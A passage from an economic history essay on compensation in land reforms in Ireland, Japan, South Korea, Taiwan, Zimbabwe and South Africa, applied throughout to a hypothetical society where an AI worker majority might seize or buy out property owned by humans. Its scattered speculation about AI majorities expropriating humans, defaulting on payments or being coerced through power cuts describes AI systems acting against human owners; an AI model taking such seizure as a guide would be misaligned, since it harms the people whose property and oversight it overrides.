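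If the agreed price was the market value, the bonus brought the compensation rate to 1.12. But a rent of £20 in 1903 might have been £31 before the courts cut it twice. The farm would have been worth about £690 at 22 times that older rent, which would make the compensation rate 0.72. This probably overstates what landlords lost because of politics, since cheap imported grain also lowered rents in England, where courts did not set them.

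The scheme ran into trouble when interest rates rose. The Treasury raised cash by selling land stock that paid 2.75 percent. If investors would pay only £85 for £100 of stock, the Treasury had to issue about £118 to raise £100 for a landlord. Interest on that stock came to £3.24 a year, so the tenant's annual payment of £3.25 left almost nothing to repay the debt. A 1909 act therefore provided for new sellers to be paid in stock instead of cash and raised the tenants' annuities to 3.5 percent.

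### When Ireland stopped paying

Most of Ireland became independent in 1922. The new government kept collecting the annuities from farmers and sending the money to London to pay the investors who held the land stock. The 1921 treaty required this, according to History Ireland's *Irish ironies*. Sheehan describes a further agreement on the annuities in February 1923.

In 1932 a new government under Éamon de Valera kept the money, about £3 million a year. It still collected annuities but soon halved them. Britain retaliated with duties and limits on Irish cattle, and the dispute lasted until 1938, when Ireland paid £10 million to settle British claims of around £100 million.

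The former landlords lost nothing from the default. Those who had sold for cash had already been paid, and investors who held land stock were protected by a guarantee that Britain honoured. British taxpayers bore most of the cost. Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin estimate in *Sovereign debt guarantees and default* that doubts about the guarantee added about 0.43 percentage points to the yearly return investors demanded.

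In the revolt models, the risk of this kind of default makes owners refuse a buyout, but the Irish owners were safe because someone else had taken on that risk.

### What inflation does to a bond

The East Asian landlords had no such protection. Suppose a state takes land worth 100 and pays with an interest-free bond for 100, repaid in ten equal yearly payments. If prices double every year, the first payment of 10 buys what 5 would have bought on the day of issue. The second is worth 2.5 and the third 1.25. All ten payments together are worth just under 10, so the compensation rate is about 0.1, before any discount for the wait.

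Japan's inflation was about this fast. According to Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform*, the government's price for 150 kilograms of rice rose from 150 yen in the autumn of 1945 to more than 6,200 yen in 1950, more than doubling each year on average.

In Seoul, wholesale prices rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 1951, the first year of the Korean War, and by 1953 they were about 26 times their 1950 level (Park 2013, *Land Reform in Korea*). If a bond issued in 1950 paid a fixed sum of 100 in five equal yearly instalments from 1951, those payments would have been worth about 5 in total at 1950 prices, even if prices had stopped rising in 1953.

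### Japan: a price fixed before the inflation

Before the war, tenants farmed nearly half of Japan's cultivated land. On December 9, 1945, General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the American-led occupation, rejected the Japanese government's first reform plan and demanded a stronger one, according to *Debating the Allied Occupation of Japan*. Parliament passed the new law in October 1946.

The Japanese state bought all the rented land of absentee landlords. Landlords who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of rented land, or more on the northern island of Hokkaido. According to Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, the state also took land above about three hectares that owners farmed themselves, for a total of 1.74 million hectares. *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) reports that the owner-farmed share of farmland rose from 51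 to 89 percent. That means about four-fifths of the tenanted land changed hands.

Officials calculated land prices in the autumn of 1945 from the price of rice and the cost of growing it. For a paddy field, the result was 40 times the official rental value used for land tax. They kept that multiple until the end of the reform, while other prices soared. Ouchi calculates that by 1950 an average paddy field cost a tenant about 5 percent of one year's harvest. At 1945 rice prices, the same sum was worth about two years' harvests.

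Landlords received most of their payment in long-term government bonds, also fixed in yen. If the land's full value in 1945 was the price of two harvests, an owner still waiting for the money in 1950 had a compensation rate of about 0.02. Owners who received cash earlier did somewhat better. Tenants could pay over 24 years, but the whole price had become so small that most didn't need to.

Ouchi concludes that the reform virtually confiscated the landlords' land. Some had forests or other businesses, and others used their education to get work in village offices and farm cooperatives, but a few became paupers. Many sued, arguing that the reform violated their constitutional right to property, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. In 1965, parliament gave former landlords a supplementary payment, long after most of them had needed it.

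### South Korea: grain bonds paid late

South Korea's lawmakers tried to protect landlords from inflation by setting their compensation in grain. This protection didn't work well, because the state decided when to pay and what the grain was worth.

Drafts of South Korea's land reform law offered landlords between 1.5 and 3 times a year's average harvest. A committee that favoured the landlords proposed the highest figure. In 1949 the National Assembly voted to pay owners 1.5 harvests and charge tenants 1.25. The government sent the bill back because it had no money to cover the difference, according to Shin's *Land Reform in Korea, 1950*. The final law set both prices at 1.5 harvests, paid at 30 percent of a harvest each year for five years. Owners could keep up to three hectares that they farmed themselves. The state deducted a share of the price owed to large landlords, rising to 47 percent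 on the largest claims.

War broke out a few months later. Shin reports that by 1954, when the payments should have ended, the state had paid only 28 percent of what it owed. It also converted the grain into cash at an official price well below the market price. Park estimates that the late payments and official prices together cut the compensation's real value to 25.3 percent of the amount promised.

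That comes to about 0.38 harvests instead of 1.5. In 1948 the American military government had set the price of formerly Japanese farmland at three harvests, which Park considers close to the real value of land before the war. Measured against that price, the compensation rate was about 0.13. Park estimates that compensation was a sixth to a quarter of the land's value. Some owners sold their bonds to brokers for 30 to 60 percent of face value because they needed the money to live on.

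The bonds were worth more to people who could afford to hold them. The state accepted them as payment for formerly Japanese-owned factories, so businessmen bought bonds cheaply and used them to acquire companies. Park names the founders of the firms now called SK and Hanwha among the buyers. The government had hoped that landlords would use their bonds to become industrialists, but only 20 of the 181 who applied for help to change occupation succeeded.

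The former tenants didn't receive what the landlords lost, at least at first. They delivered grain to the state, which paid landlords less than the grain was worth. The state spent only 53 percent of the income from its special account for landlords' farmland on compensation, and much of the rest on administration and farm improvements. Shin calculates that a farmer with one hectare owed 63 percent of the average harvest each year: 30 percent for the land, 23 percent in land tax and about 10 percent in other charges. That was more than the old rent, and by 1954 farmers were behind on 43 percent of their payments.

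The law redistributed about 577,000 hectares, including the Japanese land sold earlier. This was 39 percent of the land that tenants had farmed in 1945. Many landlords had sold privately before the law took effect. The assembly had tried to ban such sales from the day it passed the bill, but the ban had no legal force until the government published the law. Schools received twice the normal compensation, and Shin notes that some large landlords had protected their wealth by putting land into school foundations.

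### Taiwan: payment in rice and shares

Taiwan's Nationalist government had seen its currency collapse on the Chinese mainland, and found a more reliable way to pay. In 1949 it capped rents at 37.5 percent of the yearly harvest. Rents had averaged 56.8 percent in a survey the year before (Kim and Wang 2024, *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*). From 1951 the government sold public land, much of it formerly Japanese, to tenants for 2.5 harvests.

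In 1953 Taiwan's government bought rented land from landlords at the same price, letting them keep about three hectares of average paddy land or six of dry land. It paid 70 percent of the price in bonds and 30 percent in shares of state companies. The bonds were payable in rice or sweet potatoes, in two instalments a year for ten years, with 4 percent interest. An article in Taiwan Review, a government magazine, contrasted them with Japan's yen bonds, which it said had made the Japanese reform look "almost like confiscation".

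A landlord who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere would have valued the crop bonds at about 77 percent of their face value. Kim and Wang report that the bonds and shares were undervalued and that local elites soon acquired the shares. If landlords could sell the shares for only half their official value, the whole payment was worth about 1.7 harvests.

At the same interest rate, a permanent rent of 37.5 percent of the harvest would be worth 3.75 harvests, so the compensation rate was about 0.46. Against the higher rents of 1948, it was about 0.3. These estimates are rough, and a higher interest rate would raise them because it reduces the value of the lost rents more than that of ten years of instalments.

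Buyers needed no savings. For ten years, they paid about 31 percent of each year's harvest in principal and interest, and Taiwan Today puts their total annual cost at 37.5 percent of the harvest, the same share they had already been paying in rent. Sales of public and private land together transferred over 71 percent of Taiwan's rented land. Many of the people who lost land were not especially rich, since about 87,000 joint owners held nearly 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 hectares taken in 1953.

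The table compares the four reforms, with compensation rates estimated from the figures above.

| Reform | Official price | Payment | Land owners could keep | Land transferred | Compensation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1903 | About 22 years' rent, plus 12% | Cash | No limit, as sales were voluntary | Over 75% of all land, under all the acts | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Taiwan, 1953 | 2.5 harvests | Crop bonds and company shares | About 3 hectares of average paddy | 71% of rented land, including public land | 0.3 to 0.5 |
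| South Korea, 1950 | 1.5 harvests | Grain bonds, paid in cash at official prices | 3 hectares, if farmed by the owner | 39% of tenanted land | 0.1 to 0.25 |
| Japan, 1946–50 | About 2 harvests at 1945 prices | Mostly yen bonds | About 1 hectare of rented land | About 80% of tenanted land | About 0.02 for those paid last |

### Why governments acted, and why some paid more

Fear of communism was a major cause of the East Asian reforms. According to *Land Reform Program*, North Korea took about a million hectares without compensation in March 1946 and gave nearly all of it to tenants. Farmers in the South demanded land too, and the American military government began selling them formerly Japanese-owned land shortly before the 1948 election. American advisers promoted reform across Asia because they thought peasants who owned land would have less reason to support communists.

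The rulers of Japan and Taiwan also had little to lose from land reform. MacArthur owned no farmland in Japan, and the Nationalists had arrived in Taiwan as exiles with few ties to its landlords. Chiang and colleagues contrast these rulers with the governments of India, the Philippines and South Vietnam, where landowners had influential allies and reform achieved much less. This fits Albertus's finding that rulers who don't depend on landlords are more willing to take their land.

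Such rulers also had less reason to make sure landlords received full value. MacArthur's reform followed the American principle of paying for property, but nobody adjusted the price when the yen collapsed. In Ireland, by contrast, landlords had many allies in the British Parliament, especially in the House of Lords, and could refuse to sell. The terms of the 1903 Act came from an agreement between representatives of landlords and tenants, according to Ask About Ireland's *1903 Land Act*. Campbell (2003), in *Irish Popular Politics and the Making of the Wyndham Land Act, 1901–1903*, argues that historians have given Wyndham too much credit and that popular politics also shaped the law. Unrest may have made the government want a deal, but landlords got a good price partly because of their influence in London.

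South Korea also had landlords in its legislature, but it had no rich treasury that could pay owners more than it charged tenants, as Britain's did in Ireland through the 12 percent bonus, funded by British taxpayers. American aid covered much of the cost of Taiwan's reforms, though most of the landlords' compensation came from the buyers' crops and from companies the state had taken over from the Japanese.

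The new owners later helped protect the governments that had favoured landowners' interests. Chiang and colleagues compared Japanese districts in the 1955 election and found that where the share of households that received land was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between districts, right-wing parties won about 1.5 percentage points more of the vote and the Socialists about 1.5 points less. Gratitude doesn't explain this well, since the Socialists had supported the reform and led the government during part of it. Surveys from Taiwan suggest that people in areas with more redistribution cared more about political stability. AI workers who each received some property might likewise oppose further seizures, but by then the first group of owners would already have lost theirs.

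### Did the reforms raise output?

If tenants produce more once they own the land, the extra output can help pay the former landlord. Many economists long credited the East Asian reforms with much of the growth that followed. Recent studies disagree about this, partly because the old rental contracts differed.

Many Korean tenants gave the landlord half of each harvest. A tenant who worked harder to grow two more sacks of rice kept only one, while an owner would have kept both, so the extra work often wasn't worth it for the tenant. Economists call this Marshallian inefficiency, after Alfred Marshall.

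Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, compared 125 Korean counties before and after the reform. Where tenants had farmed 10 percentage points more of the land, rice yields grew about 5 percentage points more between 1933 and 1960. Counties with many tenants may have differed in other ways, and there was a war during the period, so Kim and Lee also built a model of the farm economy. In the model, the reform raises productivity by 9 percent, but it would have reduced productivity if tenants had already kept 80 percent of their harvest, because the three-hectare limit stopped the best farmers from expanding.

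Park is more doubtful. Rice output grew by 3.7 percent a year in the 1930s but by only 2.7 percent between 1957 and 1969. Landlords had spent the equivalent of about a fifth of the harvest on seed, fertiliser and other inputs, and the new owners were too poor to replace that spending. Output still rose, which Park attributes partly to state spending on irrigation. The growth rates alone can't show the effect of the reform, since many other things changed between those decades.

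In Taiwan, rice yields rose by more than 40 percent between 1950 and 1961. Kim and Wang find that the sale of public land explains at most a sixth of the increase, probably by allowing farmers on former sugar company land to plant a second rice crop. The much larger redistribution of 1953 had no measurable effect on yields. It may have created farms too small to be viable, and it pushed some women into factory work. Taiwanese tenants had paid a fixed rent instead of a share of the harvest, so they already kept anything extra they grew. Ownership therefore added less to their incentive than it did for Korean tenants.

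Kawagoe's *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan* (1999) concludes that Japanese farming grew for reasons other than land reform, possibly better technical knowledge and the return of fertiliser after wartime shortages. Ramseyer's *The Fable of Land Reform* (2015) also rejects the claim that reform raised productivity, and points out that a lease is a form of credit, which local landlords were well placed to provide. But Kitamura's *Tillers of Prosperity* finds that new owners used more machines, relied less on family labour and earned more, and that more of their children moved to cities.

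Even on the most favourable of these estimates, the extra output would not have paid for a full buyout. If a landlord took half the harvest and reform raised output by 9 percent, the gain would replace only 18 percent of the lost rent. Buyers or outsiders had to pay the other 82 percent, or landlords had to lose it. AI workers who already managed human property on a fixed rent would probably have little extra output to share, like Taiwan's tenants.

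### Who could pay for human property?

In the society of 100, the workers would have to pay for the human's property out of the 99 a year it yields, as Taiwan's tenants paid out of their harvests. On the terms of the 1903 Act, an outside treasury would pay the human the property's full value of 1,980 in cash, plus a bonus of about 238. The workers would owe the treasury 64 a year for 68½ years. That would leave them about 35 a year, raising each worker's income from 1 to 1.35.

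This depends on a lender that can borrow at about 2.75 percent when property returns 5 percent. If the lender had to pay 5 percent and wanted another half percent a year to reduce the debt, the workers' yearly bill would be 109. The property earns only 99, so they could borrow at most 1,800, for a compensation rate of 0.91, and they would gain no income until they had paid off the loan about 49 years later. A bad year could still ruin them, because an AI worker that couldn't pay for its electricity would stop running, while Korean farmers who owed too much could fall behind and borrow from moneylenders. Instalments that fell when the property earned less would be safer for the workers but would shift some of the risk to the lender.

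A human state with good credit could lend the money. It would need a reason to spend its taxpayers' money, as Britain had because it wanted peace in Ireland, and it would have to accept that the AI majority might stop paying. Britain could punish Ireland by restricting its cattle exports, but still recovered only about a tenth of what it claimed. A lender that supplied the AI majority's energy or chips might have more power over it. Human owners would be safest if they had influence over the lender's government, as the Irish landlords did.

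Rich AI founders and investors could also provide the money. They might do so to avoid a revolt, or to keep confiscation from becoming a habit that could later threaten their own property. But if they were the only possible lenders, they could offer the humans a low price and charge the workers high interest. The state could also pay some human owners with property it had taken from others. Both Taiwan and South Korea used confiscated Japanese companies as part of the landlords' compensation.

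If no outsider paid, the humans would have to accept bonds from the workers' own government, and the value of those bonds would depend on what they were paid in. Taiwan's crop bonds held their value because the price of rice kept up with other prices. A fixed payment in computing power would lose half its value every two years if hardware prices halved that often, as in the earlier example based on Hanson's growth model. Payment in energy or a share of land rents would probably hold its value better.

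Owners would also lose more from delayed payment in a fast-growing economy. At an interest rate of 45 percent, Taiwan's ten-year crop bonds would have been worth less than a third of their face value on the day of issue, even if every instalment was paid in full and on time.

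## When a poor majority won the vote: Zimbabwe and South Africa

Zimbabwe in 1980 and South Africa in 1994 are closer to the AI scenario than Ireland or East Asia. In each, a large and mostly poor black majority gained the vote while a small white minority still owned most of the good farmland and much of the capital. Zimbabwe's government seized nearly all the white-owned farms after 2000 and refused to pay for the land. South Africa's government has relied mostly on taxing the rich, and has bought most of the land it redistributed.

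### Guarantees with an end date

White settlers ruled Rhodesia, as Zimbabwe was then called, until a guerrilla war and sanctions forced them to negotiate. In December 1979, at Lancaster House in London, the two sides agreed on a constitution that gave black voters control of the government and gave whites, about 3 percent of the population, 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house. Parliament needed a unanimous vote to abolish those seats during the first seven years or to change the rules on property during the first ten, so a single white member could block either change.

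The property rules let the state take underused farmland from an unwilling owner, but the state had to pay adequate compensation promptly, and the owner could send the money abroad. In practice, the government bought farms from owners who wanted to sell.

The value of a temporary guarantee can be compared with a compensation rate. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an owner who collects a steady income for ten years and then loses the property without payment keeps 39 percent of its original value. By the same calculation, a farmer who owned land from 1980 until a seizure in 2000 kept about 62 percent, but one who bought in 1999 lost nearly everything. Many of the seized farms had changed hands since independence, often after the government had declined to buy them.

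At an interest rate of 45 percent, the first ten years of steady income would account for almost 98 percent of the property's value. But in an economy growing that fast, rents on human-owned land might rise rapidly, and most of the land's value would then come from the years after the guarantee expired.

### From slow purchase to seizure

In 1982 Zimbabwe's government planned to resettle 162,000 families on former white farms. By 1990 it had resettled about 52,000. Owners often offered poor or scattered land, and the government had other uses for its money. Britain paid half the cost of the purchases, about £44 million in all. Meanwhile, the government redistributed through its budget. The top income tax rate was around 60 percent, and primary school enrolment more than doubled.

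Parliament abolished the white seats in 1987 and, when the property guarantee expired in 1990, amended the constitution so that the state could take any farmland for "fair" payment within a "reasonable" time. But the government took few farms over the next ten years, so the end of the guarantee doesn't explain the seizures by itself.

The ruling party, ZANU-PF, was in trouble by the late 1990s. Large payments to veterans of the guerrilla war had helped cause a currency crash, and trade unions had founded an opposition party, the Movement for Democratic Change (MDC). In February 2000 the government held a referendum on a new constitution that would have let it take farms and pay only for improvements such as buildings and dams, leaving Britain to pay for the land. The constitution would also have left the president with wide powers. White farmers helped the campaign against it, and about 55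 percent of voters rejected it.

War veterans began occupying white farms within weeks, with state help. In April the outgoing parliament put the land clause into the constitution anyway. ZANU-PF had won 118 of the 120 elected seats in 1995, but in June 2000 it won only 62, against 57 for the MDC. The seizures continued until only a few hundred of roughly 4,500 white farmers were left.

Voters had just rejected a constitution that allowed confiscation, so the seizures are a poor example of a median voter choosing it. They hurt people who financed the opposition, scattered hundreds of thousands of farm workers, many of whom the government suspected of supporting the MDC, and gave ZANU-PF land to distribute. This fits Albertus's theory that rulers who don't need landowners can gain by destroying them.

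The economy collapsed. Tobacco, the main export crop, fell from 237 million kilograms in 2000 to 48 million in 2008, and national income fell by around 40 percent. The seizures clearly did great damage to commercial farming, but they can't be blamed for the whole loss, because the government was also printing so much money that prices doubled within days, foreign lenders had withdrawn, and there were droughts.

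As in Russia, production eventually recovered without the old owners getting their property back. The tobacco crop passed its 2000 level in 2018, and small farmers grew much of it. Ian Scoones and colleagues found that many families on small plots in Masvingo province were investing and doing fairly well. But the state kept ownership of the land, which made it hard for the new farmers to borrow against it.

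### What Zimbabwe has paid

In 2020 Zimbabwe's government agreed to pay about 4,000 former farmers $3.5 billion for improvements to the land, but nothing for the land itself. A year later, *Zimbabwe starts paying white farmers* (Rukuni, 2021) reported a first payment of $1 million from a state-linked mining company, while the government asked for more time to find the rest.

By October 2026 Zimbabwe had paid farmers about $508 million in compensation, according to The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026). Only $12.6 million of this was cash, or about $3,150 per farmer, and the rest was bonds in US dollars. The headline of The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe’s US$521m Farmer Compensation Bill Signals New Phase in Capital Market Re-engagement* (2026) puts the total at $521 million. The difference of about $13 million nearly matches the amount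 paid in cash, so the lower figure may count only the bonds.

The bonds pay 2 percent interest and fall due within ten years. Zimbabwe has been behind on its foreign debts for more than two decades, so an investor might want a return of 15 percent. At that rate, a ten-year bond is worth about 35 percent of its face value. If farmers received the whole $3.5 billion in such bonds in 2026, 25 years after losing their farms, the compensation rate for improvements would be about 0.1 at a real interest rate of 5 percent. It would be 0.05 for the whole farm if the land had been worth as much as the improvements. Payments so far come to less than 0.02 even for the improvements. (These estimates assume that the improvements were worth $3.5 billion when the state took them.)

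Owners whose farms fall under investment treaties with other countries have done much better. The government has paid $40 million for these 93 farms, an average of about $430,000 each, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026). The government still owes $70.5 million and has paid in full for only 16 of the farms.

Zimbabwe is compensating former white farmers now because it wants to borrow abroad again, and *Zimbabwe’s payments to former white farmers reach $508million* (2026) directly links the two. The headline *Zimbabwe to Return 67 European-Owned Farms as Harare Pushes for Debt Relief* (2026), which The Zimbabwe Mail ran in May, linked the return of some farms to the same effort.

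Some white farmers are also working the land again. The Zimbabwean reports that about 400 farm in joint ventures with black Zimbabweans who hold the land, and that another 400 kept part of their original farms. The new landholders evidently want the farmers' skills and can get them without returning ownership.

### South Africa's property clause

South African laws of 1913 and 1936 had limited black landownership to about 13 percent of the country. The white government negotiated an end to its rule between 1990 and 1994, and some of the guarantees it obtained were temporary, as in Zimbabwe. Its party was entitled to a place in a coalition cabinet for five years but left after two. The property clause, section 25 of the 1996 constitution, has no end date. Changing it requires the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces.

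The clause gave each side part of what it wanted. The state can expropriate property only under a general law and subject to compensation, and a court decides the amount if the parties can't agree. But the amount must be "just and equitable", and market value is only one of the five factors listed. The others are the property's current use, its history, past state subsidies and the purpose of the expropriation. Land reform counts as a public interest, and people who lost land under racist laws after June 19, 1913 can claim it back or receive other redress.

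In 1994 the new African National Congress (ANC) government promised to redistribute 30 percent of white-owned farmland within five years. It later moved the deadline to 2014 and missed that deadline as well. By 2018 its programmes had transferred roughly 10 percent. Estimates that include private purchases by black farmers are considerably higher.

The constitution doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to land reform in South Africa. The government chose to buy from willing sellers, although section 25 allowed it to expropriate land for less than the market price. A panel led by the former president Kgalema Motlanthe concluded in 2017 that corruption, weak political will and the diversion of money to elites had held back land reform more than the need to pay compensation had. Land reform received less than 1 percent of the national budget. Since 2006 the state has kept ownership of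 much of the land it buys and leased it out, which leaves the new farmers dependent on officials.

### Taxes and grants after 1994

The ANC redistributed much more through the budget. In 1996 whites were about 11 percent of the population and received roughly half of household income. If incomes had been equal within each group, the formula for a general tax would have given a rate of about 44 percent, with all the revenue returned to the population as grants. In fact, all South African taxes took between a fifth and a quarter of national income, and much of that paid for things such as police and interest on the national debt.

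South Africa's tax rates on the rich barely rose. The top income tax rate was 43 percent in 1994, fell to 40 percent in the early 2000s, and reached 45 percent in 2017. The tax on company profits fell from 35 to 27 percent. The government collected a one-time 5 percent "transition levy" from companies and better-off taxpayers in 1994, but it rejected later proposals for a special levy on business to pay for apartheid's harms. It raised more money mainly by collecting taxes more effectively and taxing capital gains from 2001.

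None of these taxes was based on race, but most people who earned enough to pay the higher rates in the 1990s were white. The number of people receiving social grants grew from under 3 million to about 19 million, largely because of a child grant introduced in 1998. A World Bank study of household data from around 2010 found that taxes, grants and public services together reduced the Gini index from 77 to 59. This large reduction still left South Africa among the most unequal countries in the world.

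### Holding services hostage

The economist Robert Inman and the legal scholar Daniel Rubinfeld think the structure of the South African state explains why taxes on the white elite stayed moderate. Their paper *Understanding the Democratic Transition in South Africa* (2013) describes a "hostage game". The majority controls the national government, which sets taxes. The elite controls at least one province, and provinces run services that poor people depend on, such as schools and hospitals. If the national government taxes the elite as heavily as it can, the elite's province can respond by letting those services get worse.

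A simplified version shows when the threat works. Suppose the highest possible tax would bring the majority 30 a year and a moderate tax brings it 20. In return for the moderate tax, the province provides services worth 15 a year to its poor residents, but it could cut them to a value of 3. A majority that raises the tax gains 10 every year, starting now, and loses 12 every year, starting next year. It will keep the tax moderate if

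β × L ≥ G

where G is the yearly gain from the higher tax, L is the yearly loss of services and β, as in the revolt model, measures the majority's patience. With these figures, β has to be at least 0.83. A majority with a β of 0.95 would leave the tax alone, and one with a β of 0.8 would raise it.

In an earlier paper, *Federal Institutions and the Democratic Transition*, Inman and Rubinfeld fitted their model to the South African economy at the time of the transition. They found that the bargain was stable for plausible estimates of how patient the majority was and how much it wanted to redistribute. They were less confident of its stability under Jacob Zuma, the populist president elected in 2009. In a summary for a general audience, they say that the average member of both groups is better off than if apartheid had continued.

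South African politics since 1994 only partly supports the model. The Western Cape, where the old ruling party won in 1994, fits it best. ANC premiers governed the province from 2004 to 2009, which should have removed the threat to cut services for poor people, yet national tax rates on the rich did not jump. In 2006 a national agency took over the payment of grants, so the provinces lost control of a service that mattered a great deal to poor people. The Western Cape's ruling party also needed many votes from people who weren't rich, and it could have lost the province by cutting their schools and clinics.

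Human rentiers could use a similar threat if they governed a territory that supplied AI workers with electricity or chips. They wouldn't have to work themselves, but they would need the AIs that ran the power stations to carry out the cut. The cut would also have to come quickly, because an AI that thought ten times as fast as a human, and had a β of 0.95 for each year it experienced, would have a β of only 0.6 for a calendar year. A cut that began within a few weeks might deter it, but one in next year's budget wouldn't.

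### The attempt to remove compensation

Slow land reform gave the ANC's rivals an issue to campaign on. The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a party founded in 2013, demanded expropriation without compensation. The ANC adopted the idea at a party conference in December 2017, and two months later the National Assembly voted for a review of the constitution.

In the final vote in December 2021, the amendment received 204 votes, short of the 267 it needed. The ANC and the EFF had 274 seats between them, but the EFF voted against it because the text didn't put all land in the hands of the state. Owners kept the constitutional clause because the two parties that wanted to change it disagreed about who should own the land afterwards.

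The government then tried an ordinary law, which needed only a simple majority. Ngcukaitobi (2025), in *Expropriation Act*, dates President Cyril Ramaphosa's signature to December 22, 2024, and its publication to January 24, 2025. The text, available from LawLibrary's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024), repeats the constitution's five factors and adds that it "may be just and equitable" to pay nothing for land in some circumstances. It gives four examples:

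- The owner isn't using the land and is mainly waiting for its price to rise.
- A state body got the land for nothing and doesn't need it.
- The owner has abandoned the land.
- The state has already put as much money into the land as it is worth.

The list is open-ended, so a court could approve other cases. But the state must first try to reach an agreement with the owner, who can ask a court to set the compensation. The state can still take possession during a dispute over money unless a court orders it to wait, though unpaid compensation earns interest.

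The first example could matter to human owners. It would closely fit someone who bought land and waited for a growing AI population to push up its price, but not a landlord who rented the same plot to a data centre.

The signed Act takes effect only when the president announces a starting date, and he had not done so by mid-2026, according to Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*. In August, three judges of the high court in Cape Town heard five days of argument on whether the Act is constitutional, according to Hawker (2026) in *Unpacked*. One of the challengers, the Democratic Alliance (DA), is part of the governing coalition.

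Nemakonde's *Expropriation Act case* (2026) reports that AfriForum, which campaigns for Afrikaners, argued that section 25 has no category of expropriation without compensation. The state answered that its opponents had misread the clause and should not rely on a dictionary to decide what "compensation" means. The president's lawyers also said the court could remove problematic wording to bring the Act into line with the constitution, according to eNCA's *Ramaphosa's lawyers suggest word changes from Expropriation Act* (2026). If the high court strikes down any part of the Act, its order will have no effect until the Constitutional Court confirms it.

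### Does democracy endanger rich minorities?

The law professor Amy Chua built a general theory around cases like these in *World on Fire* (2003). She calls groups such as whites in southern Africa and ethnic Chinese in Indonesia "market-dominant minorities". Free markets make them richer, while democracy gives power to a poor majority that resents them. Politicians can then win votes by campaigning against the minority. Chua expects one of three results: the majority takes the minority's wealth, the minority and its allies shut down democracy, or the minority itself suffers violence.

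The theory fits AI workers and human rentiers very closely, but the historical evidence for it is mixed. Idi Amin was a dictator when he expelled Uganda's Asians and took their businesses in 1972. The worst recent riots against Chinese Indonesians came in 1998, in the last days of Suharto's dictatorship, and the elected governments that followed removed many of the laws that discriminated against them. Albertus also found that dictatorships in Latin America seized more land than democracies did, which goes against the theory.

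The economists Dirk Bezemer and Richard Jong-A-Pin tested Chua's prediction about violence with data from around a hundred countries. They found the predicted effect in sub-Saharan Africa but not in the world as a whole. The sociologists Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min explained many recent ethnic wars differently, arguing that wars tend to break out when empires collapse and new nation-states replace them. Zimbabwe and South Africa were both replacing a form of colonial rule, so these two cases can't distinguish between the explanations.

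Malaysia shows that an elected government can redistribute wealth without taking what a rich minority already owns. After riots following the 1969 election, the government set a target for Malays and other indigenous groups to own 30 percent of company shares. Their holdings rose from about 2 percent in 1970 to 19 percent in 1990. The share held by Chinese Malaysians also rose, from 27 to 45 percent, because the economy was growing and most of the offsetting decline was in foreign ownership.

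### Why one government seized and the other mostly taxed

| | Zimbabwe in 2000 | South Africa in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| White share of the population | Under 1% | 11% |
| People living in towns and cities | About a third | Just over half |
| Farming's share of national output | About a sixth | About 4% |
| Ruling party's elected seats | 62 of 120 | 252 of 400 |

Farmland was more valuable as a political reward in Zimbabwe than in South Africa, because most Zimbabwean voters lived in the countryside. South Africa's ruling party, the ANC, also had no serious rival for years. When one came close, it was the EFF, which wasn't a party of white farmers and wanted more expropriation, so competition for votes pushed the ANC towards confiscation from 2017.

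Competition later pushed the ANC the other way. In 2024 it won only 159 of 400 seats. It could have governed with the EFF and Zuma's new party, but it formed a coalition that included the DA, which most white voters support. A minority can be safer when the ruling party needs its votes. Humans might have enough votes for that if they were a tenth of the electorate, but not in the society of a million. They could still give money to a party, but doing that made Zimbabwe's farmers a target.

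Courts protected owners in South Africa because the government obeyed them. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal stopped the city of Tshwane from expropriating a company's land, partly because the city was trying to avoid an earlier order to rehouse people living there. Ramaphosa promised to obey the ruling on the Expropriation Act, according to eNCA's *It's their democratic right to go to court* (2026). Zimbabwe's Supreme Court also ruled against the seizures in 2000, but the government forced out the chief justice, and a court with new judges approved the programme the following year. When a regional tribunal sided with the farmers in 2008, Zimbabwe ignored it, and the region's governments soon suspended the tribunal.

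Courts can protect owners who don't work, so this protection could continue after humans stop working. It would depend on AI rulers having their own reasons to obey judges, such as protecting AI-owned property.

Dependence on a rich minority's skills only partly explains why a poor majority might leave its property alone. Zimbabwe relied more on white farmers than South Africa did, but its government drove them out anyway because it cared more about staying in power than about farm output. Skilled whites in South Africa worked mostly in companies and professions, and they could emigrate. Human rentiers would have no such protection, because nobody would need their work.

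Capital protected white South Africans in a different way, because much of it could move. Several of the country's largest companies, including Anglo American and South African Breweries, moved their main stock market listings to London around 1999. A government that wanted new investment had to consider what such companies might do next. Owners don't have to work to get this protection, but they do have to control where new investment goes, so human shareholders would be no safer than landowners if their AI managers chose to keep investing in the country.

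Foreign finance may be the protection that depends least on the owners' own abilities. The ANC inherited a large public debt and needed foreign investors, who could sell the government's bonds if they feared confiscation. Zimbabwe had already lost International Monetary Fund support when it began taking farms, so it had less credit to lose. The farmers it has paid best had no skills that their neighbours lacked, but they came from countries that had signed investment treaties and now have a say in Zimbabwe's debt relief. Humans could try to hold their property through a similar foreign state, as long as the AI majority wanted something from that state.

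## When slaveholders and serf owners were paid

Between 1777 and 1888, governments ended slavery in the Americas and serfdom in Russia, and many of them compensated the owners. The owners lost a legal right to other people's labour and got cash, bonds or several more years of unpaid work in return. Taxpayers provided some of this compensation and the freed people the rest. Emancipation is the closest precedent for what a state would have to pay humans who own AI workers outright, which land reform doesn't show.

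### Britain's £20 million

In August 1833, Parliament passed an act to free more than 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in the Caribbean, and set aside £20 million for their owners. The payment equalled about 40 percent of the government's total spending that year, which Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) puts at £48.8 million. *The Economics of Emancipation* (Goldin, 1973) puts the payment at about a twentieth of national product.

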